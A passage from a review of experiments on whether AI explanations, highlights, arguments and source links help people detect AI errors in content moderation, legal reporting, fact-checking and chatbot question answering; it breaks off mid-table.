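Expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 on hard non-toxic ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on hard toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 on hard non-toxic ones. Overall accuracy was the same with GPT-3.5's explanations as with none. By a rough calculation, differences of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size when each person judges ten posts, so only the gains from the expert-written explanations are convincing.

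Naming only the targeted group did not help either, and it saved almost no time over a full sentence. People took 14.6 seconds per post when they saw only the group, compared with about 15 with a full sentence and 10.6 without an explanation. A word or two takes almost no time to read, so they probably spent the extra four seconds working out what the post had to do with that group. More people found the task mentally demanding when they saw only the group (56%) than when they saw a sentence (41%).

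It is unclear how much of the gain from expert-written explanations came from better thinking about the posts. The experts' sentence for a harmless post with swearing closely matched the instructions' definition of "lenient", so anyone who noticed the match could pick the right action without considering the post. Zhang and colleagues also scored whether people had treated the post as toxic, which ignores the difference between "allow" and "lenient" because both treat the post as harmless. On hard non-toxic posts, this reduces the advantage of expert-written over model-written explanations from 9.8 points to 2.4, so most of the advantage came from choosing between those two actions.

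BiasX provides only indirect evidence about error detection, because participants saw explanations from GPT-3.5 but never a predicted label. The explanations nearly revealed the label, though. GPT-3.5 classified each post as offensive or not before generating the explanation, and posts it classified as harmless had "N/A" in place of a targeted group, which in effect amounted to showing a "non-toxic" prediction. The evidence comes from the posts that GPT-3.5 explained wrongly, which were four of the ten hard toxic posts and one of the ten hard non-toxic posts.

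One of the four was a joke that in Alabama, a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. The expert-written explanation was that the joke implies people from Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Without an explanation, 55.4% of people judged the post correctly, but only 39.8% did with GPT-3.5's explanation. Among people who saw only GPT-3.5's label for the targeted group, 52.7% were right. That label was presumably "N/A", so the model's wrong verdict seems to have done little harm without a sentence to support it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single post that Zhang and colleagues chose as an illustration.

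People did not seem to notice the difference in quality. Among those given model-written explanations, 77.1% agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those given expert-written ones.

Newer models would mislead people less often. GPT-4, released in 2023, was right about eight of the ten hard toxic posts, compared with six for GPT-3.5. The experiment is also limited because no group saw highlights. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies in which highlights failed, but those studies used different posts and tasks. Highlights might have done just as well on the posts that contain swearing.

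### Professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator decided whether 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings, broke the platform's rules.

In one setting, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, a paragraph describing the rule the post had supposedly broken. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which marked the relevant words and labelled their role in breaking the rule. In the invented post "The Dutch are vermin", for example, it would mark "The Dutch" as the target and as a protected characteristic (here, nationality), and "are vermin" as a dehumanising comparison.

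Human annotators provided the explanations because the best available model produced too many wrong ones. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately added errors to keep the task realistic. In each setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule but had explanations that presented them as violations. Another 10% broke a rule but had a wrong explanation.

Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Generic explanations had no measurable effect on speed, which makes sense because these moderators already know the policy by heart.

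| How moderators used the explanations | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored them | 12% | 8% |

Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. Those three had all seen the structured explanations in their first batch, when they were still getting used to posts that differed from their normal work.

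The moderators worked faster, but neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. The accuracy figures are a little hard to interpret because the researchers scored professional moderators against labels from crowd workers. With no explanation, individual moderators agreed with those labels between 73% and 92% of the time, and when they disagreed, the moderators may sometimes have judged the post better.

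One type of planted error involves posts much like the quoted insult in the opening example about toxic comments. In one post, the writer quotes an insult to women and replies "Shut up". The planted explanation leaves out the reply, which the correct explanation marks as a sign that the writer rejects the insult. Accuracy on harmless posts did not fall significantly, although an incomplete explanation ought to be especially misleading here. This is probably because the moderators kept reading the posts for context, as they stressed in the survey afterwards, and used the explanations as a guide.

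This experiment suggests that explaining a decision saves time only when the explanation refers to particular words in the post. But no group saw highlights without labels, so the highlighting alone may have saved the time. The moderators also said they are usually unsure because of slang, unfamiliar symbols or missing cultural context. A structured explanation clarifies none of these, whereas a sentence explaining the Alabama joke provides the missing context. This may be why written reasons helped in one experiment and only saved time in the other.

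### Reporting illegal posts in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report content they believe is illegal. The report has to include reasons, and some platforms also make the person choose from a long list of laws the one that the content breaks. Few people have the legal knowledge to do this well.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared two AI assistants for this task. They divided 450 people in Germany into three equal groups, one of which worked without AI. Everyone looked through an invented social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For the illegal posts, they had to choose a provision of German law, write their reasons and recommend an action, such as removing the post.

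The conventional assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it, while the evaluative assistant highlighted none and listed arguments for and against several. Tim Miller proposed the second approach, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that people should decide which options to examine, and that the software should supply the evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any.

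Each person with an assistant got correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. The examples in the table are for a post that publicly incites crime by urging readers to smash up a laboratory.

| Kind of error | Provision that the AI favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Similar in meaning but wrong | Disturbing the peace by threatening to commit offences |
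| Overbreadth | Related but too broad | Forming a criminal organisation |
| Out of scope | Irrelevant | Violating someone's privacy with photographs |

Both assistants favoured the same wrong provision. The evaluative assistant did so by giving stronger arguments for it than for the alternatives, some of which had only minimal or placeholder text.

| | Conventional assistant | Evaluative assistant |
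|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative assistant chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than people with the conventional assistant, one of the largest benefits in any of these experiments. At least 46% of people with the conventional assistant rejected its wrong advice, since that many chose the correct provision and others may have rejected the advice but picked a different wrong provision. When people with the evaluative assistant chose wrongly, their choices also tended to be legally closer to the correct provision.

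The evaluative assistant's benefit depended on how plausible the error was. For near misses, it multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11. The estimate works out to about 4 for overbreadth errors, though the difference between these two could be chance. For out-of-scope errors, it works out to about 0.8, which means no advantage. People rarely need help to spot an out-of-scope error, such as classifying a call to smash up a laboratory as a privacy offence. Sekwenz and colleagues report an advantage for every kind of error, but their statistical model does not support this for out-of-scope errors.

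When the AI was right, the evaluative group did 4.7 points worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers also could not rule out a loss of 5 points, the largest they had been prepared to treat as negligible. If the loss is real, the better assistant depends on how often the AI is wrong. With *e* as the share of wrong advice, the two are equally good when

28.0 × *e* = 4.7 × (1 − *e*)

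which gives *e* ≈ 0.14. In the experiment, half of the advice was wrong, and the evaluative assistant had a large overall lead (78% to 66%). With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same figures would put the conventional assistant ahead, by about 85% to 82%. This assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way whatever the error rate, which they may not.

When the AI was right, the median person also took 32 seconds (16%) longer with the evaluative assistant, although the statistical evidence for a difference was borderline. A full-time moderator would notice the extra time, though someone who reports one post a month hardly would.

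Two trained raters scored the written reasons in the reports from 1 to 5 and found no reliable difference between people who worked alone, with the conventional assistant, or with the evaluative assistant. After an overbreadth error, 92% of the evaluative group recommended a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of the conventional group. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that weighing arguments made people more lenient. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't reliably show how often either assistant would lead to false reports.

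### More arguments or no recommendation?

The evaluative assistant supplied arguments about more provisions than the conventional one did, and it did not recommend a provision. Either difference could have produced the gain. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI, so people working alone might have done about as well as the evaluative group when the AI was wrong. In that case, the evaluative assistant would have helped mainly by interfering less with people's judgment.

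Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) separated the two changes in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to sort houses into low, medium and high prices. The evidence for each category was a set of scores showing how strongly each feature, such as age or location, pointed towards or away from that category. The AI misclassified half of the 12 houses.

| Participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Chose another answer when the AI was right |
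|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three categories, prediction hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, from 74% to 54%. Adding evidence about the other categories lowered it by only one more point. Hiding the prediction alone also made people miss far more of the correct answers, but the extra evidence recovered most of that loss. If disagreement counts as rejection, *d′* was about 0.3 when people saw the prediction, 0.1 when it was hidden, and 0.6 when it was hidden and they saw evidence about every category. This is a slightly loose use of the measure, since people can't reject a prediction they haven't seen.

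People who weren't shown the prediction often ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which category it was about. Fuller evidence, with arguments for several answers, gives little protection when the strongest arguments support the wrong one. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and in a follow-up experiment everyone who saw the fuller evidence chose "medium".

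Extra evidence seems to help less if a recommendation stays on the screen. Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for two answers alongside a recommendation, which made them more suspicious but not more accurate overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, which Miller co-wrote, reports a similar pattern. Its 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and the AI's recommendations were right 70% of the time. All three groups with a recommendation, including one that could also explore alternative interpretations, needed less evidence to accept a theme than people working alone. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who had only a recommendation. Every group got better with practice at telling real themes from false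 ones, but no group was significantly better at it than the others.

An independent test of evaluative AI found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The evaluative group received no recommendation but could click to see the evidence for and against. It had the worst average score of the five groups, though the differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of the group opened all the evidence for every stranger, which shows that people may not look at competing evidence when they have to ask for it. The study provides little evidence about error detection, because four estimates per person are too few to measure accuracy well and Kornowicz did not report results for wrong and right advice separately.

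The most likely explanation for the gain in the Digital Services Act experiment is that people resisted wrong advice because no provision was recommended, and the arguments helped them enough to find the right one. To confirm this, researchers would need one group that sees all the arguments with one provision highlighted, and another that sees only the favoured provision's arguments without a recommendation.

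Even if the benefit comes from withholding the recommendation, moderation software often cannot withhold it. When a classifier sends a moderator only the posts that look like hate speech, the moderator knows that each post was flagged as soon as it arrives. The software could still hide which rule it flagged the post for breaking, or give reasons for leaving the post up.

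## Factual claims and chatbot answers: longer explanations, combined explanations and sources

Moderators usually have all the information they need to judge a post, but people can seldom tell whether a factual claim is true by rereading it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested people on the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, which an AI had wrongly labelled true. A developer could have the AI say more about the plastic in most brands' bags, give a further reason, such as the good record of the person who made the claim, or show the documents it used, one of which mentions tea bags without plastic. Only the documents let a reader check the label against something other than the AI's own account.

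### Two explanations of one claim

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested the effect of giving people a second explanation. They had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write two explanations for each of a set of true and false claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Each explanation was two or three sentences long. The content explanation covered the claim's wording, such as vague or emotional language. The social explanation covered the speaker's job, party and past accuracy, and the occasion on which they spoke.

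One of the true claims came from Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, who said that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. GPT-4o's content explanation treated the absolute word "No" as a sign of oversimplification, and criticised the sentence for a passive construction it doesn't contain. Its social explanation supported the claim because a governor should know the state's rules and has good reason to be accurate at a news conference. Neither explanation involved looking up the law.

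Participants never saw GPT-4o's final verdict, but the explanations leaned clearly towards true or false. The researchers excluded people who couldn't tell which way the explanations leaned or whether they agreed.

In the first experiment, 213 people each judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those who got explanations answered once before reading them and once after. In the second, 231 people judged claims about either COVID-19 or politics. Most saw one explanation, answered, then saw the other and answered again. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for people who saw the content explanation first and the second for people who saw the social explanation first.

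| Participants saw | COVID-19, first experiment | COVID-19, second experiment | Politics, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.7% | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Content explanation | 73.1% | – | – |
| Social explanation | 70.6% | – | – |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 73.7%, 68.8% | 70.2%, 77.8% |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 31.6%, 35.4% | 29.3%, 22.2% |

People did best when the two explanations agreed, so Gong and colleagues recommend that systems aim for agreement. They suggest rewriting one explanation to fit the final verdict, but warn that this could make the AI look more confident than it should.

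A footnote in their paper makes this advice look risky. When they ran GPT-4o on the larger pool of claims, its final verdict was right on 87% of the claims where its two explanations conflicted. Where the explanations agreed, it was right on only 44%, so agreement in that pool meant the verdict was probably wrong.

Gong and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for right and wrong explanations, so their results don't directly show whether the second explanation helped when the AI was wrong. They also don't report how many of the agreeing pairs in the experiments were right, though the three they print all are. Their results therefore don't show what happens in the most worrying case, when both explanations agree on the wrong answer.

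The conflicting pairs come closest to a test, because one of the two explanations must be wrong. In the first experiment, people who saw conflicting explanations did no better than people who saw none (a 3-point difference, not significant). In the second, they scored 12 to 34 points below the group without explanations, and far below the 50% expected from guessing. Gong and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, but they are large enough to describe as worse performance.

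People did worse than they would have by always following the explanation they read last, or always the one they read first. With either strategy, one order would have led to the right answer on each claim and the other to the wrong one, so the scores for the two orders would add up to about 100%. They add up to 67% for COVID-19 and 51% for politics. People must have picked the wrong explanation claim by claim, which suggests that the claims themselves were misleading.

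GPT-4o wrote one content explanation and one social explanation for each claim, so whether the two agreed was fixed for each claim. People who saw agreeing explanations therefore judged different claims from people who saw conflicting ones, and their claims may well have been easier. In the first experiment, people also seldom changed their answers after reading the explanations, and the rate of change did not differ significantly between groups. Much of the 25-point gap between agreeing and conflicting pairs was therefore probably there before anyone read an explanation.

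In the first experiment, accuracy averaged 73% across agreeing and conflicting pairs of explanations, the same as with a content explanation alone. On this rough comparison, adding a second explanation did not improve accuracy overall. People still rated conflicting explanations as more useful (4.8 out of 7) than a content explanation alone (4.4) or a social explanation alone (4.6), even though they were no more accurate with conflicting explanations than with no explanation.

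### Opening the evidence

In earlier work, Linder, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) studied how the level of detail in an explanation affects people who check facts with an AI. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of that work, explanations based on highlighted words or on examples had little effect on how well people judged the claims.

Warren and colleagues added the documents. They used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, to label eight claims as true or false based on two short excerpts from web pages. Four of the labels were wrong. The model's stated certainty was above 50% for half of the right labels and half of the wrong ones, so it did not indicate which labels were right.

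The 208 participants formed three groups. One saw a verdict explanation, which was an argument for the label based on the excerpts. Another saw an uncertainty explanation, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. The third saw only the label and the certainty. Everyone could click to open the two excerpts without leaving the page.

For the tea-bag claim, the verdict explanation quoted a statement that the vast majority of brands use bags made partly of plastic. It left out the preceding words, "Yes, but not all tea bags", which contradict the label. The uncertainty explanation included those words, and a reader who opened the excerpt would find them with either explanation.

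In the first trial sessions, people often read the excerpts and ignored the AI, since the excerpts were enough to judge the claim. The researchers wanted to study how people use the AI, so they had participants choose between using its prediction and doing more research, instead of asking them whether the claim was true. Participants had five minutes for each claim.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
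|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the excerpts | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Accepted wrong labels | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Accepted correct labels | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |

Across the three groups, 64% of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People who had an explanation opened fewer excerpts, presumably because the explanation already included some of the same information.

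Reading less did not make people noticeably worse at judging the AI. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they accepted its correct or incorrect labels. If choosing more research counts as rejecting the label, *d′* is about 1.0 in all three groups. This is generous, because some people who wanted more research may not have suspected the label was wrong.

The uncertainty explanations were meant to reduce overreliance, and they may have done so slightly. But the 7-point gap between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. Each person judged only four wrong labels, and by a rough calculation, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 or 9 points between two groups. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory, which is understandable because they gave reasons both for and against the AI's verdict.

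People responded to the certainty score, accepting 63% of high-certainty labels and 47% of low-certainty ones. This did not help them in this experiment, because the AI was wrong equally often at both levels.

Every group in Warren and colleagues' study had the evidence excerpts, so the study cannot show whether opening them lowered overreliance, or by how much. Participants reported using the excerpts in 68% of their decisions, more than the explanation, the label or their own knowledge. People who trusted the AI more, and so were more inclined to accept its labels, tended to use the excerpts somewhat less.

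The excerpts were also unusually good evidence. Several came from published fact-checks, and for all four wrong labels, the excerpts plainly contradicted the label. For example, the AI said it was false that Lagan Valley is among the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but one of its own excerpts described the claim as "backed by evidence". Opening the excerpts was therefore close to seeing the answer, yet people still accepted more than a third of the wrong labels. When an AI makes a mistake because it has found a bad document, opening the excerpts would show the reader that same document.

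The excerpts were also not always independent, as both of those on tea bags came from companies that sell plastic-free ones. The researchers left out the sources' names so that people's opinions of them wouldn't interfere, and asked participants to assume that everything was reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this. Some tried to guess where an excerpt came from, and took statistics as a sign that it was trustworthy.

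### Marking the evidence for an answer

Two earlier studies of question answering found that an explanation can help people detect errors when it ties the answer to a particular piece of text. Both studies tested systems much weaker than current chatbots, but this kind of explanation is still of interest.

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, had experts mark how a passage supports an answer. The experts marked the sentence that contained the answer, then matched phrases in the question with phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. Suppose someone asks who designed the town hall in Millbrook, and the system answers "Ellen Ward" on the basis of this invented passage:

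> Millbrook's town hall dates from 1889. Ellen Ward designed the library next door.

The answer is right only if "the town hall" in the question matches what Ward designed. Anyone who tries to draw a line between the two will end up at the library instead. A plain highlight on "Ellen Ward designed" would be just as short, but readers would have to find the mismatch themselves.

Untrained raters who saw QED explanations were significantly better at spotting a question-answering model's wrong answers. Experts made these explanations by hand, so the study shows that very good explanations can help, but not whether software at the time could produce them. The written reasons that helped content moderators also came from experts, so that result has the same limitation.

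*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations taken from passages that the system had retrieved itself. People decided whether to accept or reject each answer, and these explanations could help them more than a well-calibrated confidence score did. This is a stronger result than an improvement over showing the answer alone, because explanations had failed to improve on a confidence score in the experiments with beer and book reviews.

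The best kind of explanation depended on whether people read it on a screen or heard it from a voice assistant. Readers can skim for the relevant line and go back to it, while listeners must take in every word in order. The right amount of explanation may therefore depend on the device as well as the task.

### More words about the same answer

Chatbots often give long explanations of their answers without being asked. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how likely people think the answer is to be right. Participants saw a language model's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate it.

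*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own competence, summarises experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For example, if longer explanations raise a reader's average confidence from 70% to 80% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, the 10-point difference remains and only the reader's response bias, in signal detection terms, has changed.

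The wording of an explanation can help people detect errors more than its length does. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to express doubt where the model had low confidence, people became better at recognising wrong answers. Expressing doubt this way helps only as far as the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors, which was not true of GPT-5-mini in the experiment described earlier.

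*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the experiment with census and student records, gave 320 participants help from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. The explanations were worded to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, and were all roughly the same length. They appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping them.

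People with explanations followed the AI more but were no more accurate, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at following it more when it was right than when it was wrong, and those with explanations were worse at this.

The most extreme explanations did not lead to more agreement than the neutral ones, possibly because they were too exaggerated, and people took much longer to decide after reading them. About 23% of people given persuasive explanations outperformed the AI, compared with about 31% of those given a neutral explanation or none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

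The researchers used GPT-4o and later gave the same instructions to newer models. The newer models' explanations were similar enough that the researchers would not expect very different results, but they based this on comparing the texts and did not repeat the experiment with people.

Asking a chatbot for more explanation doesn't seem to help much either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up with the same wrong answer in nine of them. The participants then tried the questions again with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

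Checking sources sometimes helped people notice ChatGPT's mistakes. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, so Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment.

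### Answers with links to sources

In the experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. As a result, the wrong answer often sounds better than the right one, which explains why people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones in the first row of the table. The last column shows the average accuracy over right and wrong answers, and guessing would give 50%.

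| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, whereas links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as an aid to error detection should. The effect of links was not large. *d′* rose from −0.3 with a bare answer to only about 0.15 with links alone.

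Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit for error detection. People rejected 32% of the wrong answers when they saw links alone, 23% when they saw links and an explanation, and 22% when they saw only the answer. Of the four displays, links with an explanation led people to accept correct answers most often. With a chatbot that is usually right, this display would therefore produce the most correct final answers, but mainly because people would agree with the chatbot more.

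The same difference between persuasion and checking appears in how participants rated each response's justification for its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they had only the explanation, they gave right answers an average of 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. When they also had links, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44. The links evidently gave at least some readers a reason to think less of a bad explanation.

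Readers could tell from a few explanations that the answer was wrong, even without links. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write an explanation for the wrong answer to each of 12 questions, and three of these explanations contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

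People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% when it was consistent. The difference is statistically significant, but the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. An earlier fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), with 16 people per condition, also found that inconsistent explanations could reduce overreliance. The high acceptance of answers that the next few lines disproved is more striking than the difference between the two rates. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining mistakes harder to spot this way.

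### Who opens the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened links for 26% of the answers that had them. They did so slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance.

| When Theta was wrong, the participant | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Had no links | 19.5% |
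| Had links but opened none | 24.2% |
| Opened at least one link | 37.0% |

People who opened links did better, but they chose to open them, so they may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Still, 63% of them kept the wrong answer, though the pages were relevant and, as far as the researchers could tell, mostly accurate. The right figure can be hard to find on a web page, and a reader who already believes the answer may stop at the first sentence that seems to fit.

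By the figures in the table, a little under half of the overall gain from links came from cases in which nobody opened one. This may be chance, or people may have inferred something from the addresses. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that links help only by letting people read the evidence.

Links can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Several participants wrote that they found Theta more believable when it gave sources, and 29 said they had disagreed with it because it gave none. Judging answers this way was reasonable in this study only because the researchers had checked that the linked pages were real and relevant. Chatbots have often cited pages that don't exist or don't support what they say, and a reader who takes the mere presence of a link as a good sign would do worse with such citations.

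Far more people looked at the evidence in the fact-checking experiment, where nearly two thirds opened all of it. The excerpts there were a few sentences long and opened beside the claim, while Theta's links led to whole web pages elsewhere. The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments would predict this difference, since a short excerpt takes much less effort to check. But the excerpts may not explain the whole difference, because Warren and colleagues also asked people directly whether they could rely on the AI, and that question is itself a prompt to check. Nobody has yet shown the same people the same wrong answers with a link, with an excerpt and with neither, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the evidence being easy to get to.

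## Why the amount of explanation often makes little difference

In most experiments so far, showing people more explanation did not help them catch more of the AI's mistakes. The table lists the main comparisons and the conditions that might account for their results.

| Task and study | What varied | Was the AI more accurate than people? | Where the errors came from | Result when the AI was wrong |
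|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Carton and colleagues | Full, partial, keyword or no highlights | No | Comments picked so that half of the predictions were wrong | No sign that full highlights exposed more errors |
| Fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan | Label with or without a heatmap | Yes, by far | Ordinary reviews, 13% misclassified | About 26% caught with the heatmap, at least 34% without |
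| Beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues | Evidence for one answer, for both or for neither | About equal | 8 errors in 50 reviews | Lower accuracy with evidence for the predicted answer than with none |
| Photographs, Shen and Huang | Five heatmaps or none | Not tested | Every photograph was mislabelled | 63% guessed the classifier's label with heatmaps, 73% without |
| Apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weights visible or hidden | Yes | Two unusual apartments, both overpriced | Smaller corrections with visible weights |
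| Hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues | Highlighted path, written directions or neither | About equal | Simulated errors in a fifth of the mazes | Fewer errors accepted with the path, no clear change with directions |
| Illegal posts, Sekwenz and colleagues | One recommended law, or arguments about several | Not compared | Planted in half of the advice | 46% chose the right law with a recommendation, 74% with arguments |
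| Factual claims, Warren and colleagues | Two kinds of explanation or none | Not compared | Four wrong labels out of eight | No clear difference |
| Yes-or-no questions, Kim and colleagues | Explanation, links, both or neither | Not compared | Planted in half of the answers | 78% of errors accepted with a bare answer, 83% with an explanation, 68% with links |

Whether explanations help probably depends on what they contain and what people do with them. The AI's accuracy relative to people does not explain when they help, since highlights failed both on toxic comments, where the model did worse than people, and on hotel reviews, where it did far better. The share of errors does not explain it either, since about half of the AI's answers were wrong in some of the failures and in some of the successes.

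### Explanations that contain nothing new

A moderator who has read "Only a moron deletes sources" has already seen the word "moron", so a highlight on it adds no information about the comment. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved a general version of this point. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is given any evidence, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let *s* stand for the truth (whether the comment is toxic), *x* for the comment, *ŷ* for the prediction and *z* for the explanation. If software computes *z* from *x* and *ŷ*, then

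*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Suppose the ideal decision-maker has read the comment and the prediction, and puts the chance that the comment is toxic at 70%. This comment and this prediction always produce the same highlight, whether or not the comment is really toxic. Seeing the highlight therefore doesn't change the 70% estimate or the best action.

By the same reasoning, an ideal decision-maker who has everything the model used to make its prediction doesn't need the prediction. The proof shows that an explanation of this kind can only help by making up for some weakness in the person who reads it. It can't show that explanations are useless in practice, because nobody would need a classifier if real people were ideal decision-makers.

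Guo and his co-authors describe two such weaknesses. Some people take in the input imperfectly, perhaps because they skimmed past the second insult, and a highlight may give them the missing evidence with less effort than rereading. Others judge the odds correctly but choose inconsistently. Directing people's attention can also backfire. Visible weights made people overlook a third bathroom, possibly because of information overload.

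People may also lack knowledge that the ideal decision-maker has. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI that scores teaching videos and gives reasons for its scores. The AI pointed out that a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts who watched the video had accepted the narrator's account, and one had commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Highlighting the narrator's sentence would not have told them what was wrong with it.

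The proof does not cover a link to a web page, because the page contains information that was not computed from the question and the AI's answer. This may partly explain why links helped people reject wrong answers when explanations did not.

An increase in accuracy does not prove that an explanation informed anyone. In the hotel-review experiment, Guo and his co-authors estimated that the random heatmap raised accuracy by 7 percentage points over the label alone (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for the real heatmap.

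#### One to five features

The same paper includes a direct test of the amount of explanation. The researchers trained two language models on online comments, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. The task was to tell from a model's behaviour whether it had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation showed one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that may correspond to recognisable concepts.

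| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 points | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 points | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 points | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 points | 3 to 5 |

For an ideal decision-maker, the value of the explanation stopped growing after three features. Readers' actual decisions kept improving up to five features, so the last two apparently helped them use information that the first three already contained.

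A language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated all the decisions in this study, so it is not one of the rare cases where a longer explanation helped people. Qwen3-14B processes every feature on the screen, which a busy person may not do. Also, the task was to audit a model's training data, so the result does not show whether extra features would help anyone spot a misclassification.

### Gains and losses that cancel

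An explanation can change people's decisions a good deal without changing their accuracy. Suppose an AI classifies 100 items into two categories and gets 80 right. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 93% and 62%. Their accuracy is 82% in both cases, because the additional right and wrong predictions they accept are equal in number.

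| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 74.4 |
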